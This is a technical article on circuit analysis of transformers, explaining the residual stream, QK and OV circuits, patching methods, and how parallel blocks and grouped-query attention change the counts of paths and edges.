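# Circuit analysis of transformers with parallel attention and MLP blocks or shared keys and values

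## Sequential blocks, the residual stream and circuits

Circuit analysis is the search for the parts of a neural network that produce a particular behaviour, and for the connections through which those parts influence each other. It is a branch of mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues describe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Most circuit work concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Researchers have most often analysed GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. In each layer of GPT-2, attention runs before a feed-forward network, and every attention head has its own keys and values. Many newer models differ in one or both of these respects, so methods built around GPT-2 need adjusting for them.

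### From tokens to logits

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector of $d_\text{model}$ numbers, and each of the model's $L$ layers, numbered from 0, adds something to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each token position the residual stream, and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each component "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and "writes" to it by adding an output vector.

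A layer has two sorts of component. Attention heads move information between token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, another name for the feed-forward network) works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to every resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. In a sequential block the MLP reads the stream after the same layer's heads have written to it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set this out in two steps. With $x^l$ for the stream that enters layer $l$, $H$ for the number of heads and $N$ for normalisation, they are:

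$$m^l = x^l + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{Attn}^{l,h}\big(N(x^l)\big)$$

$$x^{l+1} = m^l + \text{MLP}^l\big(N(m^l)\big)$$

The MLP's input, $m^l$, already contains the heads' output, so a layer's heads connect directly to that layer's MLP through the same-layer edge. After the last layer, the model normalises once more and multiplies by an unembedding matrix, which gives one number, a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

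Normalisation keeps the numbers at a workable scale during training. LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, then applies learned weights and a bias. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, does not subtract the mean and divides by the root mean square. An analyst can fold everything except the division into the neighbouring weight matrices, as Elhage and colleagues point out. The division rescales each vector by an amount that depends on the vector itself. This complicates analysis without preventing it, but makes it hard to compare the sizes of contributions that pass through different layers.

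### Heads and their two circuits

At every position, a head computes a query, a key and a value, each a vector of length $d_\text{head}$. To update position $i$, the head scores the query at $i$ against the key at every position $j \le i$. A softmax turns these scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one, called the attention pattern. The head then takes the sum of the values, weighted by $A_{ij}$, and maps it back to $d_\text{model}$ dimensions. The small models that Elhage and colleagues trained typically had 12 heads of 64 dimensions in each layer, so $d_\text{model}$ was 768. This design, in which every head has its own keys and values, is called multi-head attention (MHA).

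The usual textbook formula makes heads look more entangled than they are. It stacks the result vectors $r^1, \dots, r^H$ of all heads into one long vector and multiplies that by a single large output matrix. Cut the matrix into $H$ blocks of columns, one for each head, and the same product becomes a sum:

$$\big[W_O^1, \dots, W_O^H\big] \begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ \vdots \\ r^H \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h r^h$$

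Each head therefore adds its own vector to the stream. The heads in a layer all read the same $x^l$, and none receives another's output, so an analyst can remove one head without changing the outputs of the others in that layer.

Substituting the definitions of query, key and value gives a head in two lines (normalisation omitted):

$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_\text{head}}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

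An attention head's four weight matrices occur only in two products. The QK circuit, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, determines where the head attends. The OV circuit, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, determines what the head copies from there.

| Matrix | Shape | Role |
|---|---|---|
| $W_E$ | $d_\text{model} \times n_\text{vocab}$ | embedding |
| $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ | $d_\text{head} \times d_\text{model}$ | from the stream to query, key and value |
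| $W_O$ | $d_\text{model} \times d_\text{head}$ | from the head's result back to the stream |
| $W_{QK}$, $W_{OV}$ | $d_\text{model} \times d_\text{model}$, rank at most $d_\text{head}$ | QK and OV circuits |
| $W_U$ | $n_\text{vocab} \times d_\text{model}$ | unembedding |

These shapes treat vectors as columns. Ferrando and colleagues write them as rows, so their matrices are the transposes of the ones here. The formulas also leave out position. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token embedding, whereas models with rotary attention use position only when comparing queries with keys.

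### From a product of layers to a sum of paths

The low rank and the additivity pay off in what Elhage and colleagues call the path expansion trick. Take a model with one layer of attention and no MLP, and ignore normalisation. Write $A \otimes W$ for an operation in which $A$ mixes information across positions while $W$ acts on the vector at each position, and $\text{Id}$ for the identity. The whole model $T$, from tokens to logits, is then a product of three factors:

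$$T = (\text{Id} \otimes W_U)\cdot\Big(\text{Id} + \sum_{h} A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h\Big)\cdot(\text{Id} \otimes W_E)$$

The middle factor contains an identity because the stream carries its old content past the layer unchanged. Multiplying out gives

$$T = \text{Id} \otimes W_U W_E \;+\; \sum_{h} A^h \otimes \big(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\big)$$

Each factor in the product is a stage of the model, and expanding the product gives a sum of $1 + H$ terms, each of which is a complete path from token embedding to logits. The direct path $W_U W_E$ moves no information between positions, so it can only capture which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

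Each of the other paths runs through one head, and an analyst can read its effect from the weights. The matrix $W_E^\top W_{QK}^h W_E$ gives the attention score for every pair of tokens, and $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$ gives the effect of each attended token on every logit. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the second matrix alone has 2.5 billion entries, too many to read in full. The split between QK and OV circuits explains some odd errors. Suppose one head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Its QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV circuit makes "keep" promote both endings. The same head must then also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the heads of one-layer models.

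However, the sum is not a linear function of the input, because the patterns $A^h$ themselves depend on the tokens. Elhage and colleagues therefore run the model once, record the attention patterns, and hold them fixed, which makes the logits linear in the tokens. No similar fix works for an MLP, because its non-linearity prevents an exact split into one term per input.

### Composition, and two test tasks

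A second attention layer adds another factor to the product, and the sum grows to $(1+H)^2$ terms. With 12 heads per layer, the terms are one direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 through a pair. In the pair terms, which represent value composition, the later head copies what the earlier one wrote, and their OV circuits multiply into $W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}$.

Earlier heads can also change where a later head looks. Let $o_i$ be the total output of the first layer's heads at position $i$. The score that a second-layer head computes then has four parts:

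$$(x_i + o_i)^\top W_{QK}\,(x_j + o_j) = x_i^\top W_{QK} x_j + o_i^\top W_{QK} x_j + x_i^\top W_{QK} o_j + o_i^\top W_{QK} o_j$$

The later head reads the earlier head's output through its query when $o_i$ enters on the left (query composition), and through its key when $o_j$ enters on the right (key composition). Elhage and colleagues estimate the strength of a link from the weights alone by dividing the norm of a matrix product by the product of its factors' norms. For key composition, this ratio is $\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert / (\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert\, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert)$, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries.

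Induction, the best-known mechanism in the field, relies on key composition. It is also the simpler of two test tasks that recur throughout this literature. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the prompt "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", which a model should continue with "ley". Two heads in different layers are enough to do this. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from "ley" back to "Durs" and writes into the residual stream at "ley" that the preceding token was "Durs". In the later layer, the induction head's query at the second "Durs" matches this information in the key at "ley", so the head attends there and copies "ley" to the output.

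The minimal account of induction is correct but incomplete. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) tested it on a two-layer attention-only model in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*. On a scale where 0% means a hypothesis does no better than assuming the induction heads are irrelevant, the minimal mechanism explained 28.2% of the behaviour. Adding routes through first-layer heads at the same positions raised this to 48.6%. Evidence from larger models is consistent with this but inconclusive. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that in Pythia 1B, an open model, removing eight previous-token heads cut accuracy on artificial induction sequences from 4.05% to zero, while removing a matched random set left it at 4.40%. Because accuracy started so low, the test could show little about finer differences. Researchers often build such sequences from random tokens, which ordinary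 word statistics cannot help predict. For instance, Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, repeats a random pair A B and measures how well the model predicts B after the second A.

The other task is indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Their main measure, the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John", averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. They traced the behaviour to 26 heads. Some of these detect that "John" occurs twice. Others, the S-inhibition heads, pass this information to the name movers, which attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The S-inhibition heads act on the name movers' queries, so the central link in this circuit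 is query composition.

### Nodes, edges and how to test them

"Circuit" has a wider meaning for those 26 heads than it does in "QK circuit". Here, a model is a graph whose nodes are usually attention heads and MLPs. An edge joins two nodes when one directly reads what the other wrote to the residual stream. Since the stream is a running sum, a node's input is the sum of the outputs of all earlier nodes, and edges can skip layers. A circuit is a subgraph that accounts for one behaviour.

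In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) report 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a count that follows from the sequential design. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. A head's query, key and value count as separate receivers, and each receives from the embedding and every component in earlier layers, so 31,320 edges lead into heads. Another 1,014 lead into MLPs, including 144 from heads in the same layer. The remaining 157 lead to the logits.

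The simplest way to test a node is to ablate it, which means removing its activation and checking whether the behaviour suffers. Zero ablation sets the node's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a node's average output as a kind of constant, so they used the mean output over a reference set of prompts instead. Redundancy is a harder problem, because other heads can compensate for the ones removed. When they ablated the name movers, "backup" heads that do not normally do this job took over part of it, so the drop in performance understated the name movers' importance.

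Activation patching replaces an activation with the one from a run on a different prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions. Noising copies activations from a corrupted prompt, such as one with three unrelated names, into a clean run, and shows which of them are necessary for the behaviour. Denoising copies clean activations into a corrupted run, and shows which are enough to restore the behaviour. The two can give different results when either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, because noising one head changes nothing, while denoising either one restores the behaviour.

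Patching a node affects everything downstream of it. Path patching limits the change to chosen paths, so an analyst can test whether head A acts on head B directly or through something in between. The definition of a direct path is a convention. In the original version by Wang and colleagues, a direct path between two heads may pass through MLPs but not through other heads. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later generalised the method to any set of paths, in effect by giving each path its own copy of the input.

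Testing more than 32,000 edges one at a time is slow, and larger models have many more. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects together from gradients. For an edge from node $u$ to node $v$ the estimate is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v \mathcal{L}$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $\nabla_v \mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$. The whole graph takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The price is accuracy: Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found only a weak match with exact patching on one small model ($R^2 = 0.27$), even though the method recovered known circuits better overall than the slower search they compared it with. A refinement by Hanna and colleagues, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between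 the corrupted and the clean input, which helps where the gradient at the clean input happens to be flat. In the benchmark of Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), *MIB*, attribution methods of this family were among the best at locating circuits.

Whatever the method, researchers usually test a circuit for faithfulness by ablating or corrupting everything outside it and seeing whether the behaviour survives. This test guarantees less than it seems to. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits of heads and MLPs for six tasks in five models. With EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks. The circuits also depended heavily on the method used to find them. For the same task, EAP-IG and a second attribution method produced circuits with an overlap of 0.23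 (where 1 means identical), while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

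## Finding out which design a model uses

Before applying an edge count like GPT-2 small's to another model, an analyst has to check whether the MLP reads the residual stream before or after the layer's attention writes to it, and how many query heads share each key and value.

### Parallel blocks

Write $a^l = \sum_{h} \text{Attn}^{l,h}(N(x^l))$ for everything that the heads in layer $l$ add to the stream. The two kinds of block are then:

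$$\text{sequential:}\quad x^{l+1} = x^l + a^l + \text{MLP}^l\big(N(x^l + a^l)\big)$$

$$\text{parallel:}\quad x^{l+1} = x^l + a^l + \text{MLP}^l\big(N(x^l)\big)$$

Sequential and parallel blocks differ only in whether the MLP's input includes $a^l$, the attention output from the same layer. A parallel block has no edge from a layer's attention heads to its MLP, and no intermediate state $m^l$ to record. Its MLP still receives the output of every head in earlier layers.

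Wang and Komatsuzaki introduced the parallel block in 2021 with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Developers adopted it for speed. When they split a large model's weight matrices across several chips, each chip computes only part of each output. The chips must then add up their parts and share the total, an operation called an all-reduce. A sequential block needs two all-reduces in the forward pass, because the MLP cannot start until the attention output is complete. In a parallel block, each chip first adds its parts of the attention and MLP outputs, so one all-reduce is enough.

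Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, credit running attention and the MLP in parallel with a 15% gain in training throughput in the code behind GPT-J. The loss curves were comparable with those of the serial version, at least early in training. Google's PaLM, which has up to 540 billion parameters, used the same design, and *Simplifying Transformer Blocks* (2023) also cites a 15% gain in training speed. The design also speeds up text generation. In *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022), a serial variant of PaLM 540B took 14% longer per generation step than the parallel version on 64 chips. The gap was smaller while the models processed the prompt. Part of the advantage comes from combining matrix multiplications into fewer, larger ones, which is possible because attention and the MLP have the same input.

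Parallel blocks seem to reduce quality only slightly, though reports conflict about smaller models. PaLM's developers found a slight loss at 8 billion parameters and none at 62 billion, and expected none at 540 billion. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, note that the usual advice is to avoid parallel blocks below 6 billion parameters. They used parallel blocks in all eight sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and performance matched that of OPT models of equal size. OPT is a separate family trained on different data, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the block. Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues (2023), in *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*, tested models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and saw no measurable loss from parallel blocks.

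Sonkar and Baraniuk (2023), in *Investigating the Role of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformers*, argue that the MLP can work without the latest attention output because attention adds a vector much smaller than the stream, so $x^l$ and $x^l + a^l$ are close. They confirmed this size difference in RoBERTa-large, a text-encoding model. They also trained parallel versions of RoBERTa-large and BERT-large, starting from the sequential weights. Average scores on a set of language-understanding tasks fell from 92.8 to 92.2 for RoBERTa and from 89.6 to 89.5 for BERT, and the parallel RoBERTa had far less training data than the original. *First Attentions Last* (2025) similarly found that the MLP's input changes little from one block to the next.

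Neither result shows that the same-layer edge is unimportant in a particular circuit. A head's output can be small relative to the whole stream and still determine which name the model predicts. *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics* (2026) offers a more direct measure for sequential models, which is how much the MLP's output changes when one layer's MLP receives the pre-attention stream instead of the post-attention one. A large change means that the computation depends on the order of attention and MLP. An analyst could make the same measurement on the prompts for a single task.

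### One norm or two

A parallel block can use one norm for both parts or give each part its own. GPT-J and PaLM use one. GPT-NeoX-20B has two, because of an oversight in the code:

$$x^{l+1} = x^l + \text{Attn}^l\big(N_1(x^l)\big) + \text{MLP}^l\big(N_2(x^l)\big)$$

Black and colleagues noticed the second norm too late to restart training, but it made no difference to performance in later small-scale experiments. Pythia, which uses the same code library, also has two norms. Falcon-40B and Falcon-180B deliberately have two, while Falcon-7B has one.

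A second norm is not evidence that a block is sequential, because parallel blocks can also have two. In a parallel block with two norms, both receive $x^l$, so they subtract the same mean and divide by the same standard deviation. They differ only in their learned weights and biases, which can be folded into the next matrix.

Almazrouei and colleagues point out that this makes it possible to merge the two norms into one after training. After folding, the heads and the MLP in a layer of Pythia receive exactly the same normalised vector, as they do in Falcon-7B. In a sequential block, the second norm instead divides by the standard deviation of $x^l + a^l$, so an earlier component's output reaches the heads and the MLP of the same layer at slightly different scales.

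### Shared keys and values

A language model generates text one token at a time. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same, so the model stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. But it has to read the whole cache from memory for each new token. *Fast Transformer Decoding* (Shazeer, 2019) showed that these reads can limit speed more than the arithmetic does. With sequence length $n$, model width $d$ and batch size $b$, the ratio of memory access to arithmetic grows as $n/d + 1/b$. A larger batch reduces the second term. Shazeer proposed reducing the first with multi-query attention, in which all heads in a layer use the same keys and values. This divides the $n/d$ term by the number of heads.

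Grouped-query attention is a compromise between this and the standard design, and Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, treat both as its end points. For query head $h$ and key-value head $g(h)$, the three designs are as follows (normalisation and rotary position terms omitted):

| | MHA | GQA | MQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value heads per layer | $G = H$ | $1 < G < H$ | $G = 1$ |
| Query at position $i$ | $W_Q^h x_i$ | $W_Q^h x_i$ | $W_Q^h x_i$ |
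| Key at position $j$ | $W_K^h x_j$ | $W_K^{g(h)} x_j$ | $W_K x_j$ |
| Value at position $j$ | $W_V^h x_j$ | $W_V^{g(h)} x_j$ | $W_V x_j$ |
| Head's output at $i$ | $W_O^h \sum_j A_{ij}^h W_V^h x_j$ | $W_O^h \sum_j A_{ij}^h W_V^{g(h)} x_j$ | $W_O^h \sum_j A_{ij}^h W_V x_j$ |

Every query head keeps its own $W_Q^h$ and $W_O^h$, so even under MQA a layer has $H$ separate attention patterns. The heads in a group are normally neighbours. With heads numbered from 0, the rule is

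$$g(h) = \lfloor h / r \rfloor, \qquad r = H/G$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. *Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads* (2025) applies it to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 query heads and 4 key-value heads. Here $r = 7$, so query heads 0 to 6 use key-value head 0, heads 7 to 13 use key-value head 1, and so on.

Shazeer tested MQA on a small translation model with eight heads per layer, and widened the MLPs to keep the number of parameters equal. The decoder's time per token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds. Translation quality on the test set hardly changed. With one search method, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, was 28.5 for MQA and 28.4 for MHA. With another, it was 27.5 for MQA and 27.7 for MHA. Log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 1.424 to 1.439. Shrinking the cache by using fewer or narrower ordinary heads raised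 it more, to at least 1.480.

Ainslie and colleagues found that MQA could lower quality and make training unstable, and proposed GQA as a remedy. In T5-XXL, an encoder-decoder model, MHA took 1.51 seconds per sample and scored 47.2 on average over seven datasets. MQA took 0.24 seconds and scored 46.6. GQA with eight key-value heads took 0.28 seconds and scored 47.1, nearly matching MQA's speed and MHA's quality. They made the MQA and GQA versions by converting a trained MHA model, so these results do not show how GQA compares in models trained with it from the start.

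Almazrouei and colleagues trained decoder-only models, the type used for current language models, from scratch. At 3 billion parameters, the average score on their main set of tasks was 54.4 with MHA, 54.6 with eight key-value heads and 52.7 with one. These differences could be noise, as could any difference of up to 2.2. Prediction error, a more sensitive measure, rose from 0.807 with MHA to 0.819 with eight key-value heads and 0.825 with one, and both increases exceed the noise threshold of 0.005. The models with shared keys and values also had fewer parameters, which may explain some of the drop in performance.

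Hardware often determines $G$. If eight chips split a layer's heads, a single key-value head is awkward because every chip needs it. Almazrouei and colleagues therefore set $G$ to the number of chips that shared each layer during training, which was one for Falcon-7B and eight for the larger models. That choice doesn't depend on what the heads do, so it gives an analyst no reason to assume that heads in the same group have related functions.

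The memory saving is easy to calculate. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model architectures, works through Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, 8 key-value heads of 128 dimensions, and 2 bytes per number:

$$2 \times 36 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2\ \text{bytes} = 147{,}456\ \text{bytes} = 144\ \text{KiB per token}$$

The first 2 in the formula stands for one key and one value. The formula does not include the number of query heads. With MHA, the model would need 32 key-value heads and 576 KiB per token, so a text of 32,768 tokens would take 18 GiB instead of 4.5 GiB.

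### Reading the configuration file

Open models usually come with a small configuration file, which is the quickest place to look. For Pythia, Hugging Face's *pythia-12b-deduped / config.json* contains these lines, among others:

```
"num_attention_heads": 40,
"num_hidden_layers": 36,
"use_parallel_residual": true
```

The last line shows that the block is parallel. The file has no field for key-value heads, which in this model family means each query head has its own keys and values, so $H = G = 40$.

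The configuration of a compressed copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on Hugging Face has `"num_attention_heads": 12` and `"num_key_value_heads": 2`, so the model uses GQA with $r = 6$. The configuration has no entry for the type of block, but this doesn't show which type the model uses, because a model's code can fix the order of attention and MLP without any setting. The entry `"Qwen2ForCausalLM"` names the code to check, which runs attention before the MLP.

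Falcon-7B has both features. Almazrouei and colleagues list 71 query heads of 64 dimensions, one key-value head, a parallel block and a single norm. Field names vary between model families, so it helps to check the shapes of the weight matrices too. In the column convention, a layer's query matrices have $H d_\text{head}$ rows in total and its key matrices have $G d_\text{head}$. These totals are 4,544 and 64 for Falcon-7B, and 1,536 and 256 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Some implementations stack queries, keys and values into one matrix with $(H + 2G)\,d_\text{head}$ rows, which is 4,672 in Falcon-7B and 15,360 in Pythia 12B.

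Recorded attention patterns cannot replace this check, because software copies the shared keys and values and then returns one pattern per query head, giving $H$ patterns whatever $G$ is (*Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift*, 2026). *Negative Before Positive* (2026) mistakenly presents Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B as a comparison of MHA with GQA. *Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift* lists 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads for the Llama model, so both models use GQA, with four query heads per group in Llama and six in Qwen.

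### Confirming the block type with a test

A short experiment can confirm what the configuration suggests. It needs a tool for recording and editing activations, such as the open-source library TransformerLens.

1. Run the model on any prompt, and record the input to the MLP in layers $l$ and $l+1$.
2. Run it again on the same prompt, but add a random vector $\delta$ to the attention output of layer $l$ at one position.
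3. Compare the two MLP inputs at that position with those from the first run.

In a sequential block, the input to the layer-$l$ MLP changes from $N(x^l + a^l)$ to $N(x^l + a^l + \delta)$. In a parallel block, it stays $N(x^l)$. Pythia 12B and Falcon-7B should therefore show no change in layer $l$, and Qwen2.5-1.5B should show a clear one. The MLP input in layer $l+1$ should change in all three models. If it does not, the edit never reached the residual stream, so an unchanged input in layer $l$ is not evidence of a parallel block.

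The vector $\delta$ should be random and about as large as the attention output. If it is very small, it can be lost to rounding. If it only rescales the stream, the norm before the MLP cancels it. LayerNorm also cancels a constant added to every entry.

A similar edit checks the grouping rule. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding a random vector to one earlier token's key in key-value head 0 of a layer should change the attention patterns of query heads 0 to 5 in that layer and leave those of heads 6 to 11 unchanged.

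TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.block module* also has a separate class for parallel blocks, which covers GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Pythia, Phi, Cohere's models, CodeGen and some versions of Falcon. This class omits `hook_resid_mid`, where an analyst of GPT-2 would record $m^l$. A script that patches this point must be changed to run on these models.

### Which designs are common

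Most models with openly available weights now use GQA, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen (*PeekKV*, 2026). *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) also calls it dominant. Sebastian Raschka says it has persisted because it is robust and easy to implement. The main alternative for saving cache memory is multi-head latent attention, which stores one compressed vector per token instead of separate keys and values.

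Most current models combine GQA with sequential blocks. Parallel blocks are less common but still in use. *Command A* (2025), the technical report for a Cohere model, describes a parallel block with GQA and reports the same performance as a standard block at considerably higher throughput.

The table lists a selection of models. *Reviser* (2026) is the source for the two larger Qwen2.5 models and for LLaDA-8B, which fills in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one. For entries marked with a dash, the number is in the model's configuration file.

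| Model | Year | Block | Attention | $H$ | $G$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2019 | sequential | MHA | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| GPT-J | 2021 | parallel | MHA | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 2022 | parallel | MHA | 64 | 64 | 1 |
| PaLM 540B | 2022 | parallel | MQA | 48 | 1 | 48 |
| Pythia 1B | 2023 | parallel | MHA | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Pythia 12B | 2023 | parallel | MHA | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| Falcon-7B | 2023 | parallel | MQA | 71 | 1 | 71 |
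| Falcon-40B | 2023 | parallel | GQA | 128 | 8 | 16 |
| Falcon-180B | 2023 | parallel | GQA | 232 | 8 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2024 | sequential | GQA | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2024 | sequential | GQA | 28 | 4 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2024 | sequential | GQA | 40 | 8 | 5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2024 | sequential | GQA | 32 | 8 | 4 |
| LLaDA-8B | 2025 | sequential | MHA | 32 | 32 | 1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2025 | sequential | GQA | 32 | 8 | 4 |
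| Command A | 2025 | parallel | GQA | – | – | – |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 2026 | sequential | GQA | – | – | – |
| Nanbeige 4.1 | 2026 | sequential | GQA | – | – | – |

Group size does not always increase with model size. Llama-3.2-1B has more query heads per layer than Qwen2.5-7B but smaller groups. Group size can also vary within a family, as it does among the three Qwen2.5 models.

Some newer models do not use the same design in every layer. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined 59 model releases in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* and found that attention designs are becoming more varied, with a growing number of models mixing several kinds of layer. They chose the releases by hand, so their inventory does not measure market share. In Qwen3.5-4B, 8 of the 32 layers use full attention, and the other 24 carry information forward in a fixed-size state. An analyst has to check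 the design of such a model layer by layer, and the equations in this section apply only to the layers with full attention.

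## Listing and counting the paths in a parallel block

Without the same-layer edge, a parallel block offers fewer paths through the model. To list them, take a single layer, write $A(x)$ for the summed output of its heads and $M(x)$ for the output of its MLP, and leave out normalisation, which has no effect on what is connected to what:

$$\text{sequential:}\quad x + A(x) + M\big(x + A(x)\big)$$

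$$\text{parallel:}\quad x + A(x) + M(x)$$

Counted head by head, a parallel layer lacks $H$ edges and keeps all the others.

In a model without MLPs, the two formulas are the same, so everything Elhage and colleagues derived for attention-only models, including path expansion and the three kinds of composition, holds for both designs. In models with MLPs, the parallel design still doesn't affect connections between heads, because these always run from one layer to a later one. For example, an induction head can read from a previous-token head one layer below it in Pythia just as in GPT-2.

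### What a path through an MLP is

With frozen attention patterns, the logits of an attention-only model are a sum with one term per path. An MLP's output can't be split this way, because $M(x + a)$ does not equal $M(x) + M(a)$. Suppose an MLP takes a single number and computes $M(u) = \max(0, u - 1)$. The stream contributes $x = 1$ and the heads contribute $a = 1$, so the output is $M(2) = 1$. Removing either contribution alone reduces the output by 1, to $M(1) = 0$, so the two effects add up to twice the MLP's output.

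A path through an MLP is therefore a route along which a change in the input can travel, and its effect depends on what arrives by other routes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues make this precise by giving every route its own copy of the input. Their worked example is a two-stage network that happens to have exactly the form of a sequential block. With $A$ as the first stage and $M$ as the second, it becomes

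$$M\big(A(x_3) + x_2\big) + A(x_1) + x_0$$

All four copies normally equal $x$. To test the route through attention and then the MLP, an analyst replaces $x_3$ with an input from another prompt and leaves the other copies unchanged. The expression for a parallel block is $M(x_2) + A(x_1) + x_0$, which has no $x_3$ to replace.

Barez and colleagues similarly define the measured effect of a single edge as the model's score on the task minus its score when only the activation on that edge changes. For an edge into an MLP, this number holds only for the other inputs the MLP received on that run. A parallel block removes one source of such interactions, between the stream and the same layer's heads, but many others remain because $x$ is itself a sum of earlier layers' outputs.

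### Counting paths

Counting routes requires a convention. The simplest one follows a head only through its value input and ignores token positions. A route then has these options for getting through one layer:

| Route through the layer | Sequential | Parallel |
|---|---|---|
| past everything | 1 | 1 |
| through one head | $H$ | $H$ |
| through the MLP | 1 | 1 |
| through one head, then the MLP | $H$ | 0 |
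| **Total** | $2(H+1)$ | $H+2$ |

The choice in one layer does not restrict the choice in the next, so the options multiply:

$$P_\text{seq} = \big(2(H+1)\big)^L, \qquad P_\text{par} = (H+2)^L$$

A model shaped like GPT-2 small, with $L = 12$ and $H = 12$, has $26^{12} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{16}$ paths if its blocks are sequential and $14^{12} \approx 5.7 \times 10^{13}$ if they are parallel. The ratio is $(13/7)^{12}$, or about 1,700. If a path may also enter a head through its query or key, each layer has 74 options in the sequential model and 38 in the parallel one, and the ratio rises to about 3,000.

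The missing paths are mostly long ones. A route through a sequential layer can pass through two components, a head and then the MLP, while a route through a parallel layer can pass through only one. The longest path therefore falls from 24 components to 12. For other lengths, the number of paths with $k$ components is the coefficient of $z^k$ in

$$\big[(1 + Hz)(1 + z)\big]^L \ \text{(sequential)}, \qquad \big[1 + (H+1)z\big]^L \ \text{(parallel)}$$

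With 12 layers and 12 heads, this gives:

| Components on the path | Sequential | Parallel | Parallel as a share of sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 156 | 156 | 100% |
| 2 | 11,298 | 11,154 | 98.7% |
| 3 | 503,932 | 483,340 | 95.9% |
| 4 | 15,485,679 | 14,137,695 | 91.3% |
| 6 | $5.9 \times 10^9$ | $4.5 \times 10^9$ | 75.7% |
| 12 | $7.7 \times 10^{14}$ | $2.3 \times 10^{13}$ | 3.0% |
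| 13 to 24 | $9.4 \times 10^{16}$ | 0 | 0% |

About 99% of the sequential model's paths have more than 12 components. Both models contain nearly all the paths that are short enough to describe as a mechanism.

### Counting edges

Edges tell a much less dramatic story. The convention is the one behind GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, in which a head's query, key and value are separate receivers. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, also follow it. The sources for layer $l$ are the token embedding and $l$ earlier layers of $H$ heads and one MLP, which makes $1 + l(H+1)$. Adding them up over all layers gives

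$$S = \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} \big(1 + l(H+1)\big) = L + (H+1)\frac{L(L-1)}{2}$$

and the totals are

$$E_\text{par} = (3H+1)\,S + 1 + L(H+1), \qquad E_\text{seq} = E_\text{par} + LH$$

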